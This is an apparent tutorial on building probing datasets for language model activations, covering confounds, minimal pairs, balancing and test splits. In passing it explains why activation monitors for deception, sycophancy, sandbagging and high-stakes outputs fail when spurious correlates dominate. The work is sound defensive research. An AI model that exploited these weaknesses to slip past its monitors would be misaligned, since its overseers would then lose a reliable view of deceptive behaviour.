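# Building probing datasets that resist confounds: minimal pairs, counterfactual edits, balancing, filtering and auditing

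## What a probe learns when its training labels have a confound

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Probes take very little compute to run, and researchers use them to find out what information a model holds about a text and to monitor models in use for deception, dangerous requests and the like. What a probe detects depends heavily on its training data. Suppose someone trains a probe to distinguish computer code from prose, using a thousand samples of each, but all the code has Spanish comments and variable names and all the prose is in English. The probe can then label nearly every held-out sample correctly from the language alone. If it does, it may well label Spanish prose as code and English code as prose.

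Language in this dataset is a correlate of the label, a property of the text that varies with the label but isn't the concept itself. It is also a confound, because a probe could use it instead of the concept and the correlation may not hold in new text. Much of the work of building a probing dataset is finding confounds and removing their correlation with the label before training.

### From activations to a score

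A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called an activation, which is usually thousands of numbers long. To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations from one layer and trains a classifier on them without changing the model. Since a text has many tokens, the researcher must decide how to combine their activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six schemes for a probe that flags conversations where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The schemes that used every token did best, and using the last token alone did consistently poorly.

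Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, θ·h. The weights θ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the example's activation lies along it.

The simplest way to find θ is to subtract the average activation of the negative class from that of the positive class: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. This is the difference-of-means probe, which *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls the "mass-mean probe" and studies on true and false statements. The usual alternative, logistic regression, adjusts its weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Logistic regression optimises over all the training activations, while the difference of means uses only the two class averages (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

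Researchers test a probe in two ways. An in-distribution test uses examples held back from the training dataset, often a fifth of it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses text from sources or situations absent from the training data. The code probe passes the in-distribution test easily because the held-back examples have the same link between code and Spanish. Only an OOD test can expose the confound, and only if the new text breaks that link.

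### Ranking and thresholds

The most common measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A stricter measure is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR), which is the share of positives a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic text and reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on out-of-distribution datasets, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% FPR.

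Accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which the probe counts an example as positive. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains. If every score on a new kind of text rises by five points, AUROC stays the same, but with a threshold chosen on the old text, the probe may now label every example positive.

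In practice, a classifier's best threshold can shift on new data even when its scores still rank examples well. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) applies an activation-based score developed on ordinary dialogue to logs of AI agents. The score kept an AUROC of 0.87, but the best threshold shifted, and the old one gave an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.67. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of training, where the best threshold was 0.01 rather than the usual 0.5. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) fitted difference-of-means directions to separate compliant from rule-breaking cases. Within one benchmark, the directions had an AUROC of 0.943 on a new regulatory domain, compared with 0.952 on the domain they were fitted to.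 When entire datasets were held out, a threshold set on the other datasets gave false-positive rates as high as 77 to 94%, although the ranking was also weaker there, with a mean AUROC of 0.728.

Ranking also gets worse when the new text is different enough. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five kinds of probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For deception, three of the five reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples, but the best of them scored 0.706 on a set of role-play scenarios. For high-stakes conversations, the best AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.774. These drops alone don't prove that there was a confound. Model size probably contributes, since an earlier deception probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on the same role-play set, and the new examples may involve a somewhat different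 concept under the same name.

In other cases, researchers attribute the failure to confounds. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for a writer's language proficiency fell from 0.587 to 0.379, on a scale where 1 means full agreement with human graders, and attributes the drop to correlates such as language and topic. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes the same pattern as a general problem for probe-based monitoring. Probes for harmful requests are also known to fail this way. Sometimes the cause can be traced to a single word. One probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency".

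### Two directions and one label

A small model of the code example shows how strong this effect can be. Let y be the label, +1 for code and −1 for prose, and let z be the language, +1 for Spanish and −1 for English. Suppose that each property moves the activation along its own direction:

h = y·a·u + z·b·w + noise

The vectors u (for code) and w (for language) are orthogonal unit vectors, and the numbers a and b are how far each property moves the activation. Let q be the share of training examples in each class where z equals y. The original dataset has q = 1, and when q = 0.5, language is independent of the label.

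Among the code samples, z averages q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The mean activation for code is therefore a·u + b(2q − 1)·w, and the mean for prose is its exact negative. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference-of-means direction:

θ = 2a·u + 2b(2q − 1)·w

The direction contains both the concept and the correlate, and the correlate's component is proportional to b and to how far q is from one half. Without the noise, an example's score is θ·h = 2a²·y + 2b²(2q − 1)·z. The midpoint between the two classes is zero, so zero is the natural threshold.

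If the language moves activations three times as far as the code does (a = 1, b = 3) and q is 0.9, the score becomes 2y + 14.4z.

| Text | y | z | Share of training set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | +1 | +1 | 45% | +16.4 |
| English code | +1 | −1 | 5% | −12.4 |
| Spanish prose | −1 | +1 | 5% | +12.4 |
| English prose | −1 | −1 | 45% | −16.4 |

English code scores 2 − 14.4 = −12.4, far on the wrong side, even though one in ten training texts was a counterexample. An in-distribution test would give little sign of the problem, since accuracy is 90% and AUROC is 0.99.

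The probe's performance on new data depends on how language relates to the label there. If the two are independent, accuracy falls to 50% and AUROC to 0.75. If the relationship is reversed, so that all code is English and all prose Spanish, all code scores below all prose and AUROC is 0. If all the new text is Spanish, code scores 16.4 and prose 12.4. The ranking is then perfect, but a threshold at zero classifies everything as code, so accuracy is 50%. A correlate that takes the same value throughout the new data shifts all the scores together, which can make a threshold fail while the ranking holds.

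Even in that last case, noise makes the confounded probe perform worse than a probe that uses u alone. With noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, the confounded probe's AUROC on the all-Spanish set is about 0.71, compared with 0.92 for the other probe, because the confounded direction also picks up noise along w.

The probe classifies English code correctly only if 2q − 1 is below a²/b². With a = 1 and b = 3, the limit is 1/9, so q must be below about 0.556. Out of 1,000 training texts, at least 445 would have to be English code or Spanish prose. Because the strengths are squared, a correlate three times as strong as the concept has to be almost exactly balanced. One that is a third as strong (a = 3, b = 1) never flips the sign, even at q = 1. The most worrying correlates are therefore those that change activations a lot. In experiments that pit pairs of text properties against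 each other, the probe usually learns the property with the larger effect.

In real activations, u and w need not be at right angles. If they overlap, the score of English code in a perfectly balanced set is 2a² − 2ab(u·w). With a = 1 and b = 3, this score is negative once u·w exceeds 1/3. Balancing removes the correlate's contribution to the direction, but a strong correlate that points partly the same way as the concept can still distort the scores.

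### What logistic regression changes

Logistic regression can do better because it accounts for the spread within each class. When the language varies among code samples, their scores vary too, and the fit improves if the probe gives language less weight.

Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference-of-means direction by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which shrinks it in directions where activations vary widely within each class. The result is linear discriminant analysis. They prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes. Activations that contain a two-valued correlate don't meet the usual assumptions exactly, so the formula is only a rough guide to the size of the correlate's effect.

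In the code example, language adds a variance of 4b²q(1 − q) along w within each class, which is 3.24 at q = 0.9. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, the correction reduces the weight of w from 2.4 times that of u to about 0.17 times, and English code moves to the correct side. It would stay there up to a q of roughly 0.95, whereas the plain difference of means fails at 0.556.

The discount, though, requires a clean concept and enough exceptions to reveal the variation. With noise of standard deviation 1 in the concept, the probe misclassifies English code again at q = 0.9. With thousands of numbers per activation and only a handful of exceptions, a probe can fit those few texts by their accidental peculiarities and go on using the language for the rest. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that linear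 classifiers trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also fits most probes, can come to rely on a spurious feature even in tasks easy enough that one would expect them to succeed.

The measured gains from switching methods are modest. On the out-of-distribution conversations that Bajwa and Poesio used for high-stakes detection, logistic regression scored 0.774 and difference of means 0.737 when both averaged over all tokens. Every probe in the comparison scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on these conversations than on the in-distribution test. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), a difference-of-means probe did better.

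At q = 1, changing the method no longer helps. The language and label columns are identical, and the activation reduces to y(a·u + b·w) plus noise. A researcher who wants a code detector and one who wants a Spanish detector would give the training program the same file, so any given program would produce the same probe for both. A method may happen to favour one property, but the data can't show whether it is the right one. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about linguistic probes, where ordinary supervised probing cannot show whether a model encodes a property directly or the probe recovers it from other properties that go with it.

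They also identify the condition that fails here as positivity, a term from causal inference. It requires every combination of the properties to have some chance of occurring, which cannot always be met. For example, the Spanish noun *puente* (bridge) is always masculine, so no dataset can separate the effect of its grammatical gender from the effect of the word itself.

### Two ways to break the link

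One remedy is to pair each code sample with a prose sample in the same language, which holds the correlate constant within the pair. The terms in z are then identical in both activations, so subtracting one activation from the other leaves 2a·u plus noise. The average of these differences is the difference-of-means direction, so language does not affect this direction, whatever the mix of languages in the dataset.

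The same subtraction removes everything else the two texts have in common, including correlates nobody thought of, but it leaves in whatever differs between them. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, both texts contain the same unfinished factual statement and differ only in whether the instruction before it is to be honest or deceptive. The researchers trained the probe only on the statement's tokens, not the instruction's. But later activations still depend on earlier text, so the probe may partly detect that the model has been instructed to deceive, which is different from an intention to deceive.

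The other remedy is to make the correlate independent of the label across the whole set, without matching individual texts. If the set includes Spanish prose and English code in the same proportions as the other two combinations, q = 0.5 and the term in w vanishes from θ. Marks and Tegmark did something similar with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Among these, truth and the probability that a large Llama model assigns to the text correlate at 0.85, so a probe could score well by detecting likely text. Among the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation is −0.63. Probes trained on both sets generalised better than probes trained on the original statements alone, while probes trained only to detect likely text did worse than chance on datasets where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated.

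*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* takes a similar approach outside probing. It retrains only the last layer of image and text classifiers on held-out data in which the confound is no longer linked to the label, which amounts to fitting a new linear probe on frozen features. Balancing of this kind works only on correlates that someone has identified and can measure or vary, whereas pairing also covers unidentified ones but requires finding or writing a close partner for every text.

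## Choosing which correlates of the label to control

Dataset builders cannot balance every property of a text against the label. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the text determines the label. Holding everything about the text fixed then fixes the label too, leaving nothing to compare. Builders therefore have to choose which correlates to control. To choose, they need a definition of the label, a description of the text the probe will be used on, and a list of properties that might correlate with the label.

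### Defining the label

A good definition is one sentence that two people can apply to the same text and usually get the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues define high stakes by the possible real-world consequences of a model's output, but they gave GPT-4o looser instructions for labelling the data. It had to judge whether the situation was high-stakes, using its prior knowledge, and give a score from 1 to 10. The researchers call the concept fuzzy and subjective. When they labelled small samples by hand, pairs of annotators agreed on high or low 77.6% of the time, and only 58.3% on a set of prompts written to provoke harmful output. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o more often (86.7%), but the probe may still have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes.

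A more testable definition of deception is that the text states at least one clearly false factual claim as fact, regardless of how confident it sounds. Labellers can check each claim, and the definition tells them to ignore confident tone, a correlate of the label. Under this definition, an honest mistake counts as deception and a misleading selection of true facts doesn't, so detecting an intention to deceive requires a different definition and different data.

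The text the probe will be used on matters because a correlate does harm only where its link with the label changes. If the code probe will only be run on English text, the simplest fix is to train it on English alone. Training text often differs from the text in use more than the builder expects. McKenzie and colleagues trained on single messages averaging 99 tokens. Their test sets ranged from prompts averaging 23 tokens to tool-use logs averaging 804, and several contained whole conversations.

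### Listing the correlates

Eight kinds of correlate are worth checking in almost any text dataset. The examples illustrate how each can become correlated with the label.

| Correlate | How it can follow the label |
|---|---|
| Topic | High-stakes examples are about medicine, low-stakes ones about cooking |
| Vocabulary | Only high-stakes examples contain "crisis" |
| Length | Harmful requests have a long backstory, harmless ones are a single line |
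| Polarity | Most of the false statements contain "not" |
| Format | Deceptive examples are chats, honest ones are encyclopedia entries |
| Source | A special pipeline produced every example of a model underperforming on purpose |
| Author | The model flatters only users who ask for validation |
| Plausibility | The false statements are also bizarre |

Source is especially suspect because examples from different sources usually differ in several of the other correlates too. Plausibility is easy to miss because controlling another property can introduce a difference in it. When Amini and colleagues change the grammatical gender in a Spanish sentence about a woman giving birth to six babies, they get a grammatical sentence about a man giving birth to them. If all such edits were in one class, a probe could learn to detect implausible sentences.

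McKenzie and colleagues varied language, length, tone and prompt style. They trained probes on one value of a property, such as English, tested them on another, such as Hindi, and found no significant effect on accuracy. But each training subset had both labels in the same language, so language could not help to separate them. The result therefore doesn't show that language is harmless when it correlates with the label.

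### Telling a confound from part of the concept

Some properties on the list will turn out to belong to the concept. A simple test is to swap the property for something else that fits the context and ask whether the correct label changes. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) defines genuine correlations between words and labels in this way. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, split the test into two probabilities:

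- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the property were replaced, in a text that has both.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the property would produce the label, in a text that has neither.

In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Any other name would leave the review positive, so the name is a confound if it correlates with the label. The word "not" in "the differential will not grow" is necessary but not sufficient for a contradiction. Whether the sentence contradicts an earlier one depends on the "not", but adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence doesn't reliably produce a contradiction.

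Danger words can be incidental to the label or part of what it measures, depending on the sentence. Replacing "emergency" with "side" in the question about carrying a food delivery through the emergency exit leaves the stakes unchanged, but replacing "breathing" with "crying" in "my daughter has stopped breathing" makes them much lower. When McKenzie and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone, its most predictive words for high stakes included "crisis" and "emergency", and for low stakes "minor" and "whiskers". "Whiskers" is surely an accident of topic, but "crisis" is partly what makes a situation high-stakes, and a dataset without any such words would lose many of its clearest positive examples.

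Experiments by Joshi and colleagues suggest what effect that loss could have. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then repeatedly removed one property from its internal representations. Removing two exclamation marks, which they had planted as an irrelevant cue, had little effect on accuracy. Removing word overlap between the sentences, which is necessary in their sense, sharply reduced accuracy on the examples where overlap points to the wrong answer. Although the model was fine-tuned, the final classifiers were linear and used its internal representations, which is close to probing.

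So a necessary property should stay in the data, in both classes. For high-stakes detection, the dataset should include harmless texts about emergency exits and fire drills, and texts that describe dangerous situations in mild language. The second kind matters too, because phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the scores of McKenzie and colleagues' probes even when the situation was serious.

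Balancing a necessary property doesn't make it irrelevant. Joshi and colleagues trained one classifier only on sentence pairs with high word overlap, with the labels evenly split, and it still did poorly on pairs with low overlap. The two kinds of pairs require different knowledge. With high overlap, it may be enough to know that "whole week" means "entire week", while with low overlap the classifier may need to know that northern Canada is cold. A dataset therefore needs varied examples of each combination of label and property.

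*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts the view that every simple correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious with the view that only correlations without a direct causal explanation are. The second view is the safer guide for choosing what to remove, because the first would count any correlation between the word "not" and the label as spurious.

### Combinations that cannot occur

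Balancing a correlate requires positivity, meaning that 0 < P(y = 1 | z) < 1 for every value z of the correlate in the dataset. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity. A deterministic violation is a combination of label and correlate value that cannot exist. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy. A stochastic violation is a combination that could exist but happens to be rare or missing.

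Missing combinations are a smaller problem for probing than for most observational research, because the dataset builder can write the missing texts. Choosing each new example's label and length by separate coin flips will fill every combination, given enough examples. This applies random assignment to text, and *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that random assignment can guarantee positivity by design.

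Some combinations of label and correlate don't exist, so a dataset builder can't balance them. Because some Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, Amini and colleagues limit their study to nouns for people, most of which have both masculine and feminine forms. Studying the others, they say, would require changing the noun itself. They treat *madre* and *padre* (mother and father) as two forms of one hypothetical word for a parent. Similarly, no harmless request asks for working instructions to make a nerve agent, so a builder can't balance that exact topic. The builder can drop such requests, which narrows what the results apply to, or balance the broader topic of toxic chemicals, which has harmless requests about first aid and history. The broader match leaves the finer topic as a possible confound.

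Positivity also fails when the controls include features that define the label. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) study how properties of a text affect its readers, such as whether positive reviews increase sales. Product category needs to be controlled, since books and films may differ in both sentiment and sales. But words such as "loved" and "hated" define the sentiment, so controlling for them leaves no positive and negative reviews to compare. They argue that erasing everything that predicts sentiment is also wrong, because it would discard the product category.

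If the controlled properties predict the label well, they leave both labels plausible for few texts. When the best possible classifier using only these properties has error rate R, the share of texts for which both labels have a probability of at least α, given the properties, is provably no more than R/α. With an error rate of 1%, for example, each label has at least a 10% chance in at most 10% of texts. If the properties predict the label that well, the builder should check whether some of them are part of the label's definition.

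### Which property a probe learns

Even after these exclusions, there may be too many correlates to control. An experiment from August 2026 offers a way to set priorities. It tested 37 binary properties against each other in pairs. The properties included language, formality, hedging, the presence of code, lying and harmful advice. Of the 666 pairs, 663 allowed all four combinations of values. The experiment tested each of these pairs with the correlation in both directions, for a total of 1,326 tests.

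The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. One language model wrote passages with the required combination of properties, drawing both classes from the same pool of topics, and another checked each property separately. Simple code applied mechanical changes such as capital letters. For language against code, one of the two contests looked like this:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
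| Spanish | Training, class 1 | Held out |
| English | Held out | Training, class 2 |

The classifier's predictions on the held-out cells show which property it learned. If it puts Spanish prose in class 1 and English code in class 2, it learned language. The margin of victory is the log-odds in favour of the winning property, averaged across the two held-out cells. It is measured in nats (natural-log units), and 5 nats is odds of about 148 to 1.

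A single number per property, its strength, predicted most of the results. The expected margin between two properties is the difference between their strengths, as with Elo ratings in chess. With strengths fitted on all pairs but one, this difference correctly predicted the winner of the remaining pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned classifiers. For probes, if property A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 99.7% of cases.

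Leetspeak (writing "3" for "e" and so on) and language were among the strongest properties. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a model's reference to itself as an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for safety monitoring, because probes for the properties it most needs to detect pick up nearly any correlated property instead. Making the texts more extreme barely helped. Even when every sentence was an outrageous lie or the equivalent for another property, the average probe margin moved by 0.22 nats, while margins were often 5 to 20 nats when one property was clearly stronger.

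A property's strength in probes closely tracked how far it moves the average activation when the other property is balanced. The model from the previous section predicts this. When language and code go together perfectly in training, English code scores 2a² − 2b², where a and b are the distances that code and language, respectively, move the activation. The score is a difference between one number for each property, as in an Elo rating. Activation differences predicted strength much less well for fine-tuned classifiers.

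The ranking of properties for probes was almost the same in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on a subset of 100 pairs. Depth mattered more for some properties than others. Language was strong in the early and late layers but fell sharply in the middle ones, while lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom in all layers. Harmfulness did better against the other properties in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, although gains from scale were generally smaller for probes than for fine-tuned classifiers.

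The experiment also tested ways to get probes to learn the weaker property. When exceptions labelled by that property were added, their number mattered more than their share of the data. In the difference-of-means model only the share matters, but the probes were logistic regressions, which can make more use of a few exceptions. Adding one held-out cell to the training data moved nearly every pair towards the intended property, and classifiers then got the last cell right in 69% of cases. They failed systematically when the strength gap exceeded about 12.7 nats, and these failures mostly involved safety behaviours such as lying. Training on three of the four combinations is therefore often not enough when the concept is weak and its correlate is strong.

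These results call for some caution because an AI system carried out most of the work and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks the overall story has about an 80% chance of being right, but that at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong. The author's biggest worry is the generated data, which was only spot-checked. The contests are also artificial, since they use two perfectly correlated properties in short synthetic passages, while real datasets have many partial correlations at once.

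### Ranking the list

The practical rule is to measure how far each listed correlate moves the activations and to control those that move them most first. For each correlate, the builder collects texts with each of its two values, balanced across the label, and runs them through the model being probed. The quantity b is half the length of the difference between the two average activations at the probe's layer. The same calculation for the concept, with texts balanced across the correlates, gives a. Each measurement should use about the same number of texts, because small samples make differences look larger than they are.

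Strength must then be combined with imbalance. In the difference-of-means model, a correlate that matches the label in a share q of training examples pulls the score with a weight of b²(2q − 1), compared with a² for the concept. Take a concept with a = 1 and three correlates with invented values:

| Correlate | b | q | Pull, b²(2q − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Length | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
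| Polarity | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Polarity is the most imbalanced across the labels, but length shifts the probe's score more. A positive text that breaks the usual pattern in both length and polarity scores 2(1 − 1.35 − 0.58), or about −1.9, so the probe misclassifies it. Balancing length alone raises the score to about +0.8. Language needs no correction as long as it stays balanced.

The calculation assumes that the correlates move activations at right angles to the concept and to each other, so it is better for deciding which correlates to control first than for deciding that one can be left uncontrolled. The 2026 experiment measured which competing property dominates, but it did not test whether controlling correlates in this order produces a better probe than another order would.

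## Writing minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts with opposite labels that differ only in what the label requires. But the edit that flips the label nearly always changes something else too, and what else changes depends on where in the text the builder makes the edit.

### Three places to make the edit

| Edit | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap one slot | "Paris is in France" or "Paris is in Japan" | The word in the slot, and how probable the text is |
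| Change an appended answer | The same question followed by "yes" or "no" | The answer's wording, letter or position |
| Change an instruction | The same sentence after an instruction to be honest or deceptive | The instruction and all its effects on the model |

Marks and Tegmark built their city statements by filling the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" twice for each city, once with the right country and once with a wrong one. They drew each wrong country as often as it appeared in the true statements. China has many large cities, so if they had picked wrong countries evenly from a list, most statements ending in "China" would have been true. Matching the frequencies balances the words between true and false statements, but not the plausibility of the text. Truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 in their statements about the meanings of Spanish words, even more strongly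 than in the city statements.

Changing only an appended answer keeps the question fixed, but several properties of the answer can vary with the label. In the sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio used, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or names Kyrgyzstan. A probe trained only on such pairs could learn to detect agreement. To prevent this, 29% of the negative examples are replies that agree with a user who is right. But every sycophantic reply is false and every candid one is true, so a probe that detects false statements would score just as well. Breaking that link would require replies that wrongly contradict a user who is right.

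Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs change only the instruction, following a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). The Apollo team instructed the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. Because the same statement follows both instructions, a probe can separate the classes by how the model responds to the instruction, but not by the statement's words or plausibility.

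Some datasets are called paired even though their pairs are not minimal. In one pair from the high-stakes data, the low-stakes text is a request for help designing a park and the high-stakes text is a question about a dam that may fail. Almost every word differs, so the pair provides little of the control that a minimal pair would.

### A crossed swap

Swapping one slot changes which words appear in each class. Combining two cities with both of their countries fixes this:

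| | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | "Paris is in France" (true) | "Paris is in Japan" (false) |
| **Tokyo** | "Tokyo is in France" (false) | "Tokyo is in Japan" (true) |

Every word now occurs equally often in true and false sentences, so no single word carries information about the label. Consider a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that sees only which words a text contains, and suppose it adds up one weight per word to get a score f. The two true sentences contain the same words as the two false ones, so their scores have the same total:

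f(Paris, France) + f(Tokyo, Japan) = f(Paris, Japan) + f(Tokyo, France)

When two pairs of numbers have the same total, one pair lies between the two numbers of the other. A true sentence therefore scores higher than a false one in exactly two of the four comparisons, so AUROC within the group is 0.5 whatever the weights are. Accuracy is a less reliable check because a well-placed threshold can still classify three of the four sentences correctly.

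The same cancellation happens in the activations. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a part common to all four sentences, a part for the city, a part for the country and a part m for the particular combination. The common, city and country parts drop out of the difference-of-means direction:

θ = ½(m_Paris,France + m_Tokyo,Japan − m_Paris,Japan − m_Tokyo,France)

Once single words no longer predict the label, only the combination of city and country does. But true combinations also tend to be familiar ones, since "Paris" and "France" often appear together in all kinds of text. A classifier that sees pairs of words can memorise which ones go together. Testing on new cities exposes memorisation, but it doesn't expose a probe that detects plausible text, because "Cairo is in Egypt" is also more probable than "Cairo is in Peru". Separating truth from plausibility requires other kinds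 of statements, such as negated ones.

For a longer list of cities, the builder can shuffle the countries until every city has a wrong one. Each country then appears exactly as often in false sentences as in true ones. Marks and Tegmark instead draw countries at random, which matches the counts only on average.

Using each word equally often in true and false statements doesn't control for word order. Marks and Tegmark also wrote statements of the form "x is larger than y" for every ordered pair of 45 number words, 1,980 in all. Each number appears in 44 true statements and 44 false ones, but a statement that begins with "ninety-nine" is always true and one that begins with "fifty-one" is always false. The same statements with "smaller" reverse the link between position and truth, and adding them to the training data improved average accuracy on other datasets. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter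 Llama 2 models, probes trained on both sets of comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Data about numbers can produce a probe that works on a different topic, though a probe that detects probable text rather than truth would also do well on the translations.

### What the subtraction removes

For any pair i, the difference between the two activations has three parts:

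h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ = 2a·u + d + r_i

As in the code example, the shared context cancels, and 2a·u is the part of the difference that comes from the concept. The vector d is whatever else the edit changes in every pair, such as the effect of replacing "honest" with "deceptive" in the instruction. The vector r_i is noise plus whatever the edit changes only in this pair, such as the difference between "France" and "Japan".

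Averaging over n pairs with the same edit shrinks the r_i part roughly in proportion to 1/√n but leaves d unchanged, however large n is. Reducing d requires changing the edit or adding pairs in which the same side effect goes in the opposite direction.

Pairs can work with few examples mainly because their shared context cancels out. Suppose that topic moves activations along some direction with a standard deviation of 5, and that the concept separates the classes by 2. With 50 unrelated texts per class, the average topics of the two classes will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/50) = 1, which is half the separation due to the concept. Reducing this error to 0.1 would take 5,000 texts per class, whereas in paired data it is zero even with one pair.

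The calculation assumes that context and concept have independent, additive effects on activations. If a lie about medicine changes activations differently from a lie about geography, the average difference applies only to the dataset's particular mix of topics.

### When a classifier needs to know the pairs

A difference-of-means probe benefits from minimal pairs even if the dataset doesn't record which texts are paired, because the average of the pair differences equals the difference of the class averages. Ordinary logistic regression also benefits, because every context appears under both labels and can't predict either by itself. For both methods, the dataset only needs to contain both members of each pair.

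Other methods use the pairing itself. A researcher can train logistic regression on the differences, with h⁺ − h⁻ as a positive example and h⁻ − h⁺ as a negative one, or subtract each pair's average from both members before training. Contrast-consistent search, which Marks and Tegmark included in their comparison, needs pairs but no labels, and looks for a direction along which the two members of each pair lie far apart. These methods can help when contexts vary so much that a classifier trained on a few individual texts would fit the contexts instead of the property being probed.

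Training only on the differences between paired texts discards information that the probe may need. A deployed probe scores one text at a time, and that text's context is part of its activation. Suppose the positive and negative texts score 4 and 2 in a medical pair, and −2 and −4 in a cooking pair. The positive text scores 2 higher in both pairs, yet a threshold at zero misclassifies half of the texts, and AUROC over all four is 0.75. Training on differences alone can't reveal this problem, but logistic regression on individual texts can, because it accounts for the spread within each class. Whatever the training method, the test should score texts individually.

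A builder can still use the differences to check a dataset, by measuring how closely each one agrees in direction with their average. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, higher agreement predicted better steering (changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations). But high agreement doesn't prove that the pairs isolate the concept, because a side effect shared by every pair also makes the differences agree.

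### Which token to read

In the language models discussed here, each activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones. The two members of a pair therefore have identical activations before the edit, and their activations can differ only at the edited token and later.

The edited token is often a poor place to read activations, because its activation strongly reflects which word it is. Marks and Tegmark mostly read activations at the full stop after the statement. When they read them at the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

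To choose the position, they gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same statement about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Activations at the last word and the full stop had a large effect. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the full stop had this effect for city statements but not for Spanish translations, so the best position can depend on both the model and the text.

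With instruction pairs, researchers leave the instruction out of the probe's input because it would give the label away. Bajwa and Poesio also cut off the statement's last five words, since the complete fact would be true under both instructions. A fragment such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" can still become a truth or a lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) leave out the last five tokens for a similar reason. They trained 2,000 deception probes with different settings, and the choice of tokens within the statement explained only 0.6% of the variation in AUROC.

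When the two texts in a minimal pair differ in an appended answer, a probe can read either the answer or the text after it. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probe reads the whole reply but not the user's claim, because a probe on the claim could just detect that the claim was false.

### Keeping pairs together in the test split

If a researcher splits the texts at random, with 80% for training, about four in five test texts will have their partner in the training set. The test then no longer measures how well the probe works on new contexts, and its result can be too high or too low.

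Write the two members of a pair as s + g and s − g, where s is what they share, measured from the average of the whole dataset, and g is half their difference. Training on the positive member tends to move the probe's direction towards s + g. This changes the negative partner's score in proportion to

(s + g)·(s − g) = |s|² − |g|²

The negative partner's score rises if the shared part is larger, making the probe look worse than it is, and falls if the difference is larger, making the probe look better than it is.

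In the crossed swap, a bag-of-words baseline that classifies three of the sentences correctly must get the fourth wrong. If a positive score means true, the equation above gives f(Tokyo, France) = f(Paris, France) + f(Tokyo, Japan) − f(Paris, Japan). When the classifier has fitted the three sentences on the right, the first two scores are positive and the third is negative, so the total is positive and the classifier labels the false sentence true. A random split could therefore push the baseline's accuracy below chance, which might wrongly reassure the builder that the dataset has no surface cues.

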